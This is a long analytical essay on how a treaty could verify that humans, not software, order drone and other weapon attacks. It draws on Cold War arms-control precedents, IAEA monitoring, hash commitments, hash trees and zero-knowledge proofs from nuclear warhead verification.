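The Cold War provides a better test, because in two cases the same rivals failed to agree and later succeeded. In the first, a proposed missile freeze failed in the 1960s over inspections, but the two sides agreed to the SALT I limits in 1972 without any. Moscow was reluctant to accept inspectors, and American officials privately decided in 1964 that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own production facilities either. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to satellites, which could observe silos and submarines but not count missiles. That would also explain why the limits applied to launchers. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on the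 visible differences that had developed between missiles and space rockets. Both explanations are plausible, and it is hard to tell which mattered more.

The second pair of negotiations concerned intermediate-range missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could not track reliably. From 1980 to 1983 the United States asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials gradually realised that Soviet inspectors would gain the same access to American stealth and radar work. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty avoided such broad access by placing continuous monitoring at the gates of one missile factory on each side. An X-ray scanner at the Soviet factory could distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one without revealing other details of the permitted missile.

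The INF case supports the model well, since the two sides agreed after the inspections became less revealing, but Soviet politics had changed too. Mikhail Gorbachev and his colleagues decided that the army mainly wanted to conceal its disorganisation, and they overruled it. A less revealing scanner might have achieved little under an earlier Soviet leadership. Public offers of inspections are also unreliable evidence of what a state would accept, because the United States sometimes offered inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, expecting the Soviet Union to refuse.

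Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but the figure does not measure how much of that spending better monitoring could have prevented.

### Better analysis makes old restrictions weaker

Negotiating a short list of harmless data to share may not solve the problem, because the data may not stay harmless. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains why. It discusses a possible US-Chinese agreement to monitor the computing power used to train advanced AI, but the argument also applies to weapons. AI that helps a monitor find violations can also help it infer other things from the same data. Records of when chips were busy or out of service, combined with satellite images and data on hiring and power consumption, could reveal a laboratory's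 development schedule.

Daley describes a feedback loop. A state that fears what others could infer from its data releases less of it, which leaves the other side less certain that the state is complying. The other side improves its analysis and asks for more access. The first state then has to assume the worst about what a stronger analyst could learn and becomes even less willing to share. Better monitoring technology can therefore make an agreement harder to reach. Domestic opponents can add to the pressure by treating any remaining doubt as proof that nobody can verify the agreement.

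In the example of the drone at the bridge, even if A released only the time of each attack order, B could compare the times with its own records of explosions, radio signals and weather. After a few thousand attacks, B might be able to estimate how many operators A had, when they changed shifts and which conditions grounded the drones. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) raises the same concern about AI-assisted intelligence: a state used to know roughly what it needed to hide, but this becomes less clear when an adversary can combine many incomplete details.

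Daley warns of this loop but does not establish how often it would defeat an agreement. Better analysis can also help agreements by letting states learn enough from satellites alone, which is why Vaynman expects cheap small satellites to make some agreements easier. But satellite images cannot show who ordered an attack, so they would help less in verifying a human-control rule than a limit on missile silos.

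### Continuous monitoring that states did accept

States have accepted continuous monitoring in peacetime, sometimes by their main adversary. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union stationed teams of 30 monitors beside missile assembly plants in each other's territory. The monitors lived near the site, watched its perimeter and controlled the gates, but did not enter the factory. They inspected objects large enough to contain a banned missile, using simple measurements and, when necessary, an X-ray scanner.

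The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, installs video cameras and tamper-indicating containers in nuclear facilities. If these indicate that nobody touched a store of material between two dates, its inspectors do not need to measure it again.

Under the START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, shared the data their missiles transmitted during flight tests and promised not to encrypt or jam the signals, apart from 11 permitted exceptions a year. This may be the nearest precedent for a feed from a drone, and it weakens any claim that armed forces will never disclose how a weapon performs.

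All these arrangements involved facilities or tests in peacetime. A missile factory doesn't move and the other side already knows where it is, so learning that a lorry left on Tuesday does little to help anyone destroy the factory. A drone, however, is moving and hard to find, so its position is useful to an enemy. Nobody is trying to shoot the missile down during a flight test, and both sides had time to plan which tests to keep secret.

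The cameras and factory gates also kept evidence separate from secrets, which is hard to do with a combat feed. An IAEA camera can watch a container that nobody should open, and for most of the year it records nothing of interest. The scanner at the Soviet factory could measure one section of a missile and ignore the rest. Even so, Coe and Vaynman report that the Soviet side later complained that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than the agreement allowed. With the drone, the organisation needs to know what the sergeant saw, when he gave the order and whether it arrived, which is the same information B would want.

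Vaynman uses the term "demonstrable control" for a state's ability to limit what a monitor collects and to confirm that the limit holds. A fixed camera allows a good deal of this control because both sides can agree on its resolution and direction. A human inspector allows less, since the state cannot fully control where the inspector looks or what they remember. Some disclosures remain dangerous however well a state controls the equipment. If an inspector needs a list of military base locations, for example, an adversary could use that list to choose bombing targets.

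Speed matters less in monitoring a nuclear store than it might seem. Baker notes that the IAEA sets the frequency of its inspections by how long a state would need to turn diverted material into a weapon, typically every one, three or twelve months. A camera can record continuously without anyone watching live. Likewise, a drone could record every second of an attack without anyone being told about it that day.

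### Secrets that fade and secrets that last

A's gain from waiting depends on how long B could use the information. The periods in this table are rough estimates, and a fast-moving war would shorten some of them.

| What the data reveal | How long an enemy could use it |
|---|---|
| Position of a drone in flight | Minutes |
| Position of a mobile operator | Hours, or until the crew moves |
| Plan for an attack | Until the attack takes place, which may be months |
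| Usual tempo and tactics | Months, until the force changes its habits |
| Range of a camera or resistance of a link to jamming | Years, while the equipment stays in service |
| Weaknesses in recognition software | Until the state corrects them in every drone, possibly years |

A delay of six months removes much of the danger of a live feed. By September, B gains nothing from learning where A's drone was on 3 March. The sergeant's old position is also worthless if he has moved, and the attack his unit was preparing has either happened or been called off. The delay does not protect a fixed headquarters that A is still using, so even old positions need checking before release.

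Delay does much less to protect information about equipment. If A's camera can't distinguish a truck from a decoy beyond four kilometres, B can use this for as long as A flies the same camera. Vaynman recounts a similar worry from 1979, when American officials feared that the Soviet Union had obtained details of the US reconnaissance satellites meant to verify the SALT II agreement. Knowing the satellites' limits would have helped the Soviet Union hide from them for years.

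Daley's point about analysis also means that a recording may become more revealing over time. A video that looks harmless in September could expose a flaw in the recognition software three years later, when B has better tools. A long series of old positions may reveal habits A still has. A could probably release the time of the sergeant's order after a few months. It might have to withhold the video until it retired the camera, unless it could prove what the video contained without showing it.

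## How could sealed records show afterwards that a human ordered an attack?

Suppose State A keeps the engagement record of the bridge strike (the video, commands, times and identities it stored for that attack) secret for six months. During that time, its technicians could change the time of the order, or replace a video in which nobody touched the controls with one in which the sergeant did. A promise to hand over the record later is therefore of little use unless A fixes the contents on 3 March, while still keeping them secret. Cryptography lets A do this with little effort.

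### Fixing a record without showing it

A hash, the short code that could reveal altered drone software, can also seal a record. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns any input, from a sentence to an hour of video, into a code of 64 characters. For the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", the code begins d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop to the end of the sentence produces a very different code, which begins ef537f25.

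A could hash its record on 3 March and give the code to the treaty organisation. When A hands over the record in September, the organisation hashes it again and compares the two codes. The March code serves as a commitment. In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, Perry (2025) says a secure commitment must be hiding, so that nobody can work out the data from the code, and binding, so that A cannot later produce different data that fit the same code.

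A plain hash does not always hide its input, because B may be able to guess the input and check the guess without reversing the hash. Suppose A commits only to the minute of the order, 14:06. A day has 1,440 minutes, so B can hash them all on a laptop in well under a second and see which one matches A's code. If A adds a four-digit operator number, there are 14.4 million possibilities, which B can still check in seconds or minutes.

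A can prevent this by putting a long random number in front of the data before hashing them. A 128-bit number has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer testing a billion billion per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. A stores the number with the data and reveals both together. A full video contains enough camera noise that nobody could guess it bit for bit, so the random number matters mainly for short entries that A seals separately, such as a time or an operator's code. Gubrud and Altmann do not mention a random number in their scheme, but one would be very easy to add.

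A second random number can show when A sealed the record. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposes that North Korea commit to a complete list of its nuclear sites at the start of talks and reveal them gradually, so that the United States would not get a list of targets if the talks failed. Each entry would include a random number from the inspectors, which proves that North Korea made the commitment after receiving it. For drones, the organisation could publish a new number every hour. If A's record contained the number for 14:00, A must have sealed it after 14:00 and before the organisation received the hash, although the video inside could be older.

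### From the console to the drone

Gubrud and Altmann based their 2013 scheme on hashes, and Altmann restated it in 2024 with some changes. They assume that states would accept inspections and recording devices with publicly known designs if these revealed very little and did not cost too much.

At A's ground station, the console stores the video and other data on the sergeant's screen, the commands, and codes identifying the sergeant and the responsible commander. Another camera films the console and the sergeant's hands on the controls. The identity codes could be stored in physical keys that the weapon needs to work, and each person would have to account for their own key. The engagement record ended with the attack order in the 2013 version, but continues until shortly afterwards in Altmann's later version. A keeps the record itself.

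The recording is useful only if the rule defines what counts as selecting a target. Gubrud and Altmann complain that a 2012 Pentagon directive left unclear whether an operator had to move a cursor onto the target or could just say "go" if there was only one. They suggest requiring one unmistakable action to select the target whenever there is any ambiguity, and another to start the attack. An inspector could then see whether the sergeant watched the truck for four minutes or approved the software's suggestion after one second.

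A looser rule would need a different record. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states in September to keep paragraph 36 of the Geneva experts' draft, which includes oversight by a "responsible chain of command". A record for that rule might have to show who authorised a mission and what limits they set, but not a separate order for each target.

A glass box, a recording device whose hardware and software everyone may examine, sits beside the console. It stores the hash of the engagement record and the time of the attack order but never receives the video. The hash and the time together form the use-of-force identifier.

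The drone also carries a glass box, which stores the time and a hash of the drone's data when the missile launches. The box may detect the launch itself, rely on a signal from the drone, or do both. The drone keeps the data until A's crew downloads them. Immediately after the attack, the console sends its use-of-force identifier over the ordinary radio link, and the drone's glass box stores that too. The stored identifier shows that this drone was in contact with this console.

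Suppose the sergeant gave the order at 14:06:40 and the missile launched at 14:06:43. If the drone's glass box had recorded the launch at 14:06:30 instead, the order could not have caused it, whatever the video showed. But an order that comes before a launch does not prove that it caused the launch. The sergeant could have pressed a button that no longer worked, and the software could have fired by itself three seconds later.

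The comparison also depends on the two clocks agreeing. A quartz clock off by 20 parts per million gains or loses about 1.7 seconds a day, so two such clocks drifting in opposite directions would be more than three seconds apart after a day. Satellite navigation signals could correct them, but armies often jam those signals. The two glass boxes could instead compare their clocks whenever the radio link worked and store the difference.

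### What the treaty organisation would hold

A would register every remotely operated weapon with the treaty organisation. Inspectors would periodically download the contents of the glass boxes and check that the boxes worked and that A had installed them properly. Altmann adds a faster route, in which ground stations transfer their codes to a national server and the organisation collects them over a secure channel. With inspections alone, the bridge strike might go like this:

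| Time | What happens | What the organisation holds | What it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | A registers the drone, and inspectors check both glass boxes | The registration | A has this drone and this console |
| 3 March, 14:06:40 | The sergeant orders the attack, and the console's glass box stores the time | Nothing new | Nothing |
| 3 March, 14:06:43 | The missile leaves, and the drone's glass box stores the time and a hash | Nothing new | Nothing |
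| 3 March, 14:06:45 | The console sends its identifier to the drone | Nothing new | Nothing |
| 31 March | Inspectors download both glass boxes | Two hashes, the two times, and the drone's copy of the console's identifier | An attack took place, the order came first, and the drone and console were in contact |
| 12 April | B complains and supplies its jamming logs | B's account of the place and time | Which attack B means |
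| 3 September | A hands over the record and the drone's data at the organisation's request | The data needed to check both hashes | Whether A has changed anything, and what the sergeant saw and did |

If B broke into the organisation's database, it could learn the pace of A's attacks from the times stored with the hashes. Gubrud and Altmann say an intruder would find only "strings of gibberish", but this is true only of the hashes. A could prevent this by sealing the times too, each with a random number, but the organisation would then have to wait until September to check whether the order came before the launch.

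Choosing how often to collect the codes is also hard. If a shell hits the ground station on 20 March, the console's identifier is lost unless the organisation already has a copy or the drone's glass box survives. Daily uploads would reduce this risk, but they would give anyone who had penetrated the organisation a nearly current count of A's attacks. Monthly uploads would reveal less to an intruder, but more identifiers would be lost when equipment was destroyed.

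### Which records would the organisation open?

Altmann would let the organisation request records at random or when it has doubts about an attack. A decade earlier, Gubrud and Altmann had focused more on inquiries into suspicious events and mentioned a quota of random inspections only as a possibility. Random requests seem necessary because the victims of an autonomous attack may not survive to complain, and survivors may not know what selected them as targets.

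Altmann suggests two warning signs of autonomy, which are reactions too quick for a human and a swarm that splits into more independent groups than a realistic number of operators could control. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, adds that investigators could use intercepted orders and evidence from wreckage, such as flight logs. A recovered drone that had no means of receiving commands would be strong evidence of autonomy. A weapon can be autonomous without a specialised AI chip, so Kallenborn goes too far in saying that a drone without one is probably not autonomous. He is more cautious about what investigators can recover, because military drones may destroy themselves or encrypt their data.

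These clues do not have to be very reliable. If six out of seven accusations based on them are wrong, the clues cannot support a verdict, but they may still justify opening a record that can clear the accused. In the bridge case, B's jamming logs would probably be enough to justify a request. But each request also makes A give up some secrecy, and B might invent complaints to get A's video shown to an analyst it had bribed. A treaty would therefore need to limit how many records one side could challenge.

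If A hands over the record in September and its hash matches the one collected in March, A has not changed the record since sealing it. If the hashes differ, A may have forged the record, or a disk may have failed. Even one damaged bit changes the hash, so A would need to keep several copies, and the treaty would need a rule for lost or damaged records.

A record can match its hash even if it was false when A sealed it. If A had played an old video on the console while the sergeant pressed a disconnected button, the record of that staged scene would still match. The hash also cannot show whether the sergeant really selected the truck, so somebody has to watch the video and judge that.

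Writing about nuclear warheads, Perry likewise notes that any verification system depends on accurate underlying data. The United States and Russia already track their warheads in databases, and both have strong reasons of their own to keep them correct, since a wrong entry could mean a missing bomb. Armies have less incentive to keep accurate records of who ordered a drone strike. An army wants to know what it hit and whether the missile worked, but it may lose nothing by recording a sergeant's name beside a decision that software made.

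### Drones that do not come back

Inspectors can read the drone's glass box only if the drone survives. Many small drones explode on their targets, and according to Kallenborn, Ukraine and Russia have both built and fielded more than a million drones. This is a much larger problem for the scheme now than it was in 2013, when armed drones were mostly aircraft that returned to base.

For weapons that destroy themselves, Altmann proposes that the drone send its pre-attack data to the control station immediately. The station would store the data and compute both hashes. He says the rules for this still need working out.

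This would give the organisation something to examine, but the second hash would lose much of its value. With two glass boxes, A would have to falsify evidence in two places. If the station computes both hashes, the organisation depends on A's equipment in one place, and no surviving device has independently recorded what the drone did.

The data also stop when the link does, which may be well before impact. With a last-mile drone, the record might show the pilot marking one tank and then end. If the software switched to another tank during the last four seconds, the record would not reveal it, though the position of the burnt tank might if someone could examine the site. A treaty could accept the pilot's mark as the order and require evidence only up to that point, but that evidence would not show whether the software later switched targets.

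B might shoot down one of A's drones after an attack and capture its glass box. B could learn little from the box, which holds only hashes and times, but A would have to encrypt the drone's own data well enough that B could not read them. If B offered the box to the organisation as evidence, A would say that B had tampered with it, and the organisation would need a way to check whether that was true.

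### When the radio link fails

Neither version of the scheme deals with lost links, which is a serious gap, since B alleges exactly this at the bridge. Gubrud and Altmann treat the console's identifier on the drone as evidence that the two were in contact at the time of the attack. But the console sends it after the launch, so it strictly shows only that they were in contact afterwards. A lawful attack may leave no identifier on the drone if jamming starts at the wrong moment:

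| What happened | Console's glass box | Drone's glass box |
|---|---|---|
| The order reached the drone, and jamming cut the link at 14:06:44, just after the launch | Order at 14:06:40 | Launch at 14:06:43, no identifier |
| Jamming had cut the link at 14:03, the order never arrived, and the software fired | Order at 14:06:40 | Launch at 14:06:43, no identifier |
| Jamming had cut the link at 14:03, nobody gave an order, and the software fired | No entry | Launch at 14:06:43, no identifier |

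Only the first attack was lawful. The glass boxes would expose the third but could not distinguish the first from the second, which is the one B says happened. The drone's own data might show which of the two occurred if they include every command it received, but the scheme does not clearly require this.

The console could attach a new random code to each order, and the drone's glass box would store the code and its time of arrival before the missile left. The sealed record would then contain the code only if the drone had received an order before firing. An adversary could not put the state operating it in violation simply by jamming the drone, because a remotely operated drone is not supposed to fire without an order. This change would need testing, especially on small drones, whose electronics have little room to separate the glass box from the software it checks.

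### Guns that must fire by themselves

Gubrud and Altmann would exempt some defensive systems, because a person may be too slow to stop an incoming missile or shell. An exempt system would have to defend a place or vehicle with people in it, have a human supervisor, and wait for a human decision for as long as safety allowed. It could never fire at people on its own.

A Phalanx in automatic mode fires without an attack order, so its record would have to show who switched on the mode, who was supervising, what the radar detected and how much time remained. Suppose the radar detects a missile 6 kilometres from a ship, approaching at 300 metres per second, and the gun has to fire before the missile comes within 2 kilometres. The crew have about 13 seconds to decide. If the gun fired after one second, the crew could have had about 12 seconds more.

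The organisation could calculate this from a sealed radar track, but it would have to know how far away the radar can detect a missile and how late the gun can fire. Those facts could help an enemy for as long as the gun stayed in service, so A might have to wait decades before it could safely open such a record. Altmann lists these systems among the subjects that still need investigation. The simplest treaty might require states to declare where they have these systems and to seal the times when somebody turned the automatic mode on and off.

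### How well tested is any of this?

Nobody seems to have published a prototype, a simulation or a detailed critique of the scheme. iPRAW's *Verifying LAWS Regulation* (2019), a four-page paper from an international expert panel, discusses challenges and possible solutions but does not aim to present a verification regime. Altmann himself calls for simulations, hardware tests with states' cooperation, and a systematic study of cheating.

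He does not expect technology or money to be much of an obstacle. Armed forces routinely record their remotely controlled attacks, suitable software already exists, and the extra cost would be negligible compared with that of developing and maintaining the weapons. This argument is convincing for an aircraft like the Reaper, but less so for a drone that costs a few hundred dollars and flies once, since a tamper-resistant device might cost a noticeable fraction of that.

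The most similar system with working software is Perry's, which is designed for nuclear warheads. Whenever a state moves or repairs a warhead, it sends the other side a cryptographic commitment to the details. Each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so the state cannot rewrite an earlier entry without breaking the chain. At agreed intervals, the other side asks to see parts of the contents of some commitments it chooses. A team from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023, and the code is public.

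The prototype makes it more plausible that states could exchange sealed records in practice, but it is much weaker evidence that glass boxes would work in a war. Warheads spend most of their time in storage, their guards are not normally under fire, and nobody has to prove who pressed a button during radio jamming.

States could try out the scheme with drones before agreeing on a treaty. Altmann suggests a voluntary version in which a trusted intermediary holds the hashes and confirms, when asked, that a recording is authentic. Two countries could test this during exercises by comparing the sealed records with what observers saw.

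### How long should a record stay closed?

Altmann wants the organisation to request records once they no longer matter for the conflict. He expects a delay of months, though "likely not much longer than one year". In a long war, records could still matter after that time, so the two conditions may conflict, and he does not explain which should prevail.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began in February 2022, so with a one-year delay, the first records would have become public while the war was still going on. The German research institute GIGA (2026) names Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan as places where states or armed groups have deployed autonomous weapons. Public evidence about who or what decided particular attacks is less complete than GIGA's list suggests, but a treaty would have to cover wars like these.

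Suppose a war lasts four years and A's attacks are spread evenly over it. With a one-year delay, A would have to make three-quarters of its records available while it was still fighting. If the organisation instead waited until the war ended, attacks would go unexamined for two years on average, and those from the first week would go unexamined for about four years.

Opening records during the war would be dangerous even after a year, because A may still be using the same equipment and tactics. The records also identify operators and commanders, whom B could try to kill or put on trial. A government that expected this would have a strong incentive to stop cooperating as soon as it was losing. The organisation could reduce the risk by examining records in a closed room and publishing only its verdicts, but A would still have to trust the examiners.

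Waiting for the end of the war would protect more of these secrets, but A could use autonomous weapons for the whole war before anyone found out. Evidence also disappears. The sergeant may die, the unit may disband, and a shell may destroy the only archive. If A loses the war or its government falls, there may be nobody willing or able to produce the records. Some wars have no clear end. The Korean War stopped with an armistice in 1953, and the two sides have never signed a peace treaty.

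A long delay also gives researchers more time to find weaknesses in the hash function, though this is probably the easiest problem to solve. Philippe and colleagues note that researchers eventually produced two different documents with the same code under SHA-1, an older function. A state that could do this might prepare two records with the same code before sealing, one true and one that looks lawful, and choose between them later. Replacing a record it had already sealed would be much harder. For a 256-bit code, brute force takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts to find another input that matches an existing code, compared with about 2¹²⁸ to find any two inputs that share a code.

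Philippe and colleagues recommend combining several hash functions and making new commitments if doubts arise about the old ones. Perry combines functions by joining a code from an American one to a code from a Russian one, so that neither country has to trust the other's function. A would then have to defeat both functions to substitute a record. This method protects secrecy less well, since one badly flawed function might leak information about the data. That is another reason to add random numbers.

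Opening the records after a fixed period of about a year, with a limited right to postpone, looks better than waiting for peace. A might be allowed to hold back a small share of the requested records each year, much as START I let each side encrypt the data from a few missile flight tests. Without a limit, A would postpone the records that showed a violation. Even a small quota would let A hide some violations for longer, so the organisation would have to open the postponed records eventually.

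If A wants to release the command log after six months but keep the video closed for longer, it has to seal the two separately on 3 March. If a single hash covered the whole record, the organisation could not check the log without also having the video.

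## How much can be proved without opening the record?

If State A seals the video separately, it can release the command log and keep the video closed. But the camera that filmed the bridge strike may stay in service for decades, so State A may need to keep the video closed for that long. The treaty organisation would need a way to check what matters in the video without getting a copy.

### Letting inspectors see only part

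The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has rules for a similar problem. A party that suspects another of cheating can call for a challenge inspection. The inspected state must let inspectors in but may limit what they see, an arrangement known as managed access. It may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, and restrict the analysis of samples to whether a banned chemical is present. It may also ask the inspectors to pick a few buildings at random instead of entering all of them. The two sides negotiate the details on site, and the inspection lasts no more than 84 hours unless they agree to extend it. If the state keeps the inspectors away from an object, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the object has nothing to do with the suspected violation.

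No party called for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well these rules would work in a real dispute.

A could apply similar limits to the bridge video. An inspector might watch it once in A's defence ministry, without a phone or notebook, and with the recognition software's labels masked. The inspector would still remember a good deal. Hiding more would also remove evidence, because a picture blurred enough to conceal the camera's range may no longer show whether the sergeant could see what he was aiming at.

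A blurred video also has a different hash from the original, so it can't be checked against the March hash. Somebody has to check the original before blurring it, and that person sees everything. A machine could do this instead, but both sides would have to trust it.

Since the 1990s, nuclear scientists have worked on information barriers, which are boxes that measure a warhead, process the secret measurements internally and show the inspector only whether the warhead passed. American scientists demonstrated one to Russian visitors at Los Alamos in August 2000. It tested plutonium for six properties, such as a mass above an agreed threshold, and gave a pass or fail for each. British and Norwegian teams later built a simpler barrier together.

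The inspector may suspect that a box built by the warhead's owner always shows a pass, and the owner may suspect that a box built by the inspector secretly stores the measurements. One remedy is to build several identical boxes and let the inspector choose at random which one to use and which one to take home and dismantle. The boxes have to be simple for this to work, and a processor that handles video is much harder to check than one that counts neutrons.

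Information barriers also work only for questions that a measurement can answer. A box could compare the time of the sergeant's order with the time of the launch, but no agreed measurement would show whether he had really selected the truck.

### Opening one record and leaving the rest sealed

A simpler way to protect most of the records is never to open them. If the organisation picks 300 of A's attacks at random, examines them fully and finds that none broke the rule, it can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all A's attacks did. This holds whether A made 3,000 attacks or 300,000, as long as the organisation judges each record correctly. But A has to commit to every record beforehand and be able to open one without disclosing anything about the others.

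The escrow that Philippe and colleagues designed for North Korea's nuclear sites does this with a hash tree. Suppose there are only four sites. North Korea hashes each site's entry, then hashes the first two hashes together and the last two together, and then hashes those two results into a single code called the root. Changing any entry would change the root, so publishing the root commits North Korea to all four. To open the entry for Site 4 later, North Korea hands over its text, the hash of Site 3 and the combined hash of Sites 1 and 2. The United States can recompute the root from these and learns nothing about the other sites.

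The full design covers the whole country with a grid of points one minute of latitude and longitude apart, which gives 7 × 6 × 60², or 151,200 points. Each point has its own leaf, a place at the bottom of the tree. North Korea converts the point's coordinates to binary and joins them to get an 18-bit number. Each bit specifies a left or right turn on the route from the root to the leaf. Philippe and colleagues expect only 100 to 200 of the leaves to contain a site. The rest contain a sealed statement that the point is empty, and from outside they look the same as the leaves with sites.

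If the United States suspects a secret site, it can name the coordinates and ask North Korea to open that leaf. If the leaf lists a site, inspectors can visit it later. If the leaf lists no site, North Korea has to accept a special inspection to prove that nothing is there. Leaving out a site is therefore risky for North Korea, because it cannot add the site to the tree after the United States asks about it.

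The outer message of each entry gives the facility's type, location and status, along with the hash of an inner message. The inner message lists the warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium, and North Korea can keep it sealed until shortly before an inspection. If North Korea makes a new declaration every few months, it signs each one and chains it to the last with a hash, so it cannot later deny or rewrite any of them.

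Nobody has published a version of this for drones, but designing one would be straightforward. Suppose the war covers an area of 100,000 square kilometres. Each day, A could make a tree with one leaf for each square kilometre in each hour, which comes to 2.4 million leaves, each with a 22-bit path. The leaf for the bridge between 14:00 and 15:00 would contain the sealed record of the attack on the truck, and nearly all the others would contain a sealed "no attack" record. A would send the organisation only the root, which is the same length whether A made no attacks that day or 5,000. An intruder in the organisation's database could therefore no longer learn the pace of A's attacks from the times stored with the hashes.

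When B complains, it names a place and hour, and A has to open the leaf for them. Checking that leaf against the root takes 22 extra codes, which total only 704 bytes with a 256-bit hash. If the leaf records "no attack" but investigators find a crater and fragments of A's missile, A has made a false declaration, even if a human did order the strike.

Each empty leaf would need its own random number. Without one, every "no attack" leaf would have the same hash, and opening the bridge leaf would reveal whether the square next to it was empty too. The treaty would also have to limit B's questions, or B could ask about every square and map all of A's attacks.

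A could also divide each record into layers, with the time and type of weapon outermost, then the command log, then the video. The glass boxes would still be needed, because A would build the tree at the end of the day and could alter a record before then. A would have to put the use-of-force identifiers in the leaves so that the organisation could compare them with those it collects from the boxes.

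### A lottery for missile silos

Patton and Podvig's 2025 report *Verification Without a Treaty*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), shows how a state could use sealed entries without any agreement. They call this demonstrative verification because the state chooses a limit and then proves to the public that it is keeping it.

In Patton and Podvig's example, a state with 300 missile silos promises to put missiles in no more than 100. It publishes a list of all 300 silos and, separately, hashes of 200 entries, each naming an empty silo. Every six months, a random draw picks entries for the state to reveal, and the state then opens one of the silos while commercial satellites are overhead. The draw could use the EuroMillions lottery or a University of Chile service that generates random numbers partly from earthquake signals. The draw takes place one day before the state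 opens the silo, which they consider too late for the state to remove a missile. After ten years, the state would have opened only 20 silos.

Cheating would be easier than this suggests. Suppose the state deploys 150 missiles, leaving 150 silos empty, but still has to publish 200 entries. If it lists 50 loaded silos as empty, each demonstration has a one in four chance of exposing it. It would do better to list 50 of its empty silos twice, because then every silo it opened would be empty. Patton and Podvig try to prevent this by drawing two entries each time and checking that they name different silos. But only 50 of the 19,900 pairs would match, so a draw would catch the state about 0.25 per cent of the time. Repeated draws from the same list would probably expose the duplicates within a decade, but the state may make a new list whenever it wants.

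A drone force could use the lottery too. Even without a treaty, A could publish its roots and let a public draw decide which attack's record to open. This would be less convincing than an open silo, because anyone can buy a satellite picture of the silo, while the evidence about the sergeant comes almost entirely from A's own equipment.

### Comparing warheads without measuring them

The state could remove the weakness in the silo scheme by proving that its 200 sealed entries are all different without revealing them. A zero-knowledge proof can do this, because it proves that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data.

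Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston applied the idea to nuclear warheads in a 2014 paper in *Nature*. Inspectors want to know whether a warhead that a state presents for dismantling is real. They already accept another warhead as genuine, perhaps because they picked it at random from a deployed missile. They could compare the two by firing neutrons through each and recording how many come out at every point, but the resulting picture would reveal the warhead's design.

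Glaser and his colleagues propose that the owner load each detector beforehand with a secret count that cancels out the warhead's image. Suppose the genuine warhead lets about 1,800 neutrons through to one detector, and the two sides have agreed on a total of 5,000. The owner loads that detector with about 3,200. At a denser spot, where only 600 neutrons get through, the owner loads about 4,400. If the warhead is genuine, every detector shows about 5,000, so the inspector sees a blank image.

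Neutron counts vary randomly, by about 71 either way for a count of 5,000, and the owner varies the loaded counts in the same way so that the noise reveals nothing either. If the owner has substituted another material and 2,100 neutrons get through instead of 1,800, the detector shows about 5,300. The extra 300 is more than four times the normal variation, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

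The owner could try to cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake warhead. To prevent this, the owner has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly picks which set goes behind the accepted warhead and which goes behind the other. Half the time, a set loaded for the fake will end up behind the accepted warhead and produce an image that isn't blank. The chance of cheating through ten rounds without being caught is less than one in a thousand.

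The 2014 results came from computer simulations. In 2016 a Princeton team that included Glaser tested the method on patterns of steel and aluminium cubes. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) proposes another comparison with a trusted "golden copy", in which the equipment records only counts, not an energy spectrum that might reveal the design.

This method can't simply be transferred to attacks. It relies on comparing a warhead with another of the same design, and the strike at the bridge has no accepted copy to compare it with.

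### A proof that an entry follows the rules

The "warhead passport" of Perry and his co-author Daniil Zhukov, a chain of sealed entries about a warhead, is more useful here because the system checks the entries against rules. Each entry has eleven fields, including the time, location, operation and people responsible. With each new entry, the state sends a zero-knowledge proof that the change from the previous one obeys the treaty. The rules require, for example, that times only move forward, that journeys take a plausible number of hours, and that dismantling happens at approved sites. The other side learns that the entry obeys the rules but not where the warhead is, and the sealed entries don't show how many warheads there are.

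To produce the proof, a computer translates the rules into simple equations, called constraints, that hold only if the entry is lawful. Perry's prototype uses about 23 million of them. On a rented cloud computer, it took about 4 minutes to prepare the data and 33 minutes to make each proof. The proof was 384 bytes long, and the other side could check it in about 25 milliseconds.

The proofs also rely on public numbers that the states generate at the start from secret random values. Anyone who kept those values could forge a proof. The states can generate the numbers jointly, so that forging a proof would require every participant's secret values. B could then prevent this kind of forgery by destroying its own.

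The system also allows for accidents. In one of Perry's examples, Russia sends a warhead by rail on a journey that should take between 72 and 80 hours, but a blizzard delays the train by a day. Russia cannot prove that the journey met the time limit, so it marks the entry as an exception and reveals its explanation. The United States then either accepts the explanation or refers the case to a joint commission. A drone treaty would need something similar for broken clocks and lost links. But there would be many more exceptions in a war, and a state could hide violations among them.

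Opening some fields of an entry may also reveal information that was not in those fields. If the United States reveals that an entry records a repair in Texas, and a warhead cannot change location during a repair under the rules, Russia also learns where the warhead was in the previous entry. In a drone record, opening the operator's code for two attacks an hour apart could show B that one crew handled both, and how long the crew took to move from one target to the next.

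### Which facts about the bridge strike could A prove?

No published design applies zero-knowledge proofs to drone strikes, so what follows is extrapolated from the warhead passport. The most useful statement to prove would probably be that a registered operator's key signed the order before the missile was launched.

Before the war, A would give each operator a secret digital key and place the matching public keys in a hash tree. The organisation would hold only the root. On 3 March, the sergeant's key would sign the order, along with its time and the random code that the drone's glass box stores when an order arrives. A could then prove five things together: the key is registered in the tree, the signature is valid, the drone stored the same code before firing, the order came before the launch, and all these data match the hashes collected from the glass boxes. The organisation would not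 learn who the sergeant was, where he sat or how quickly he fired.

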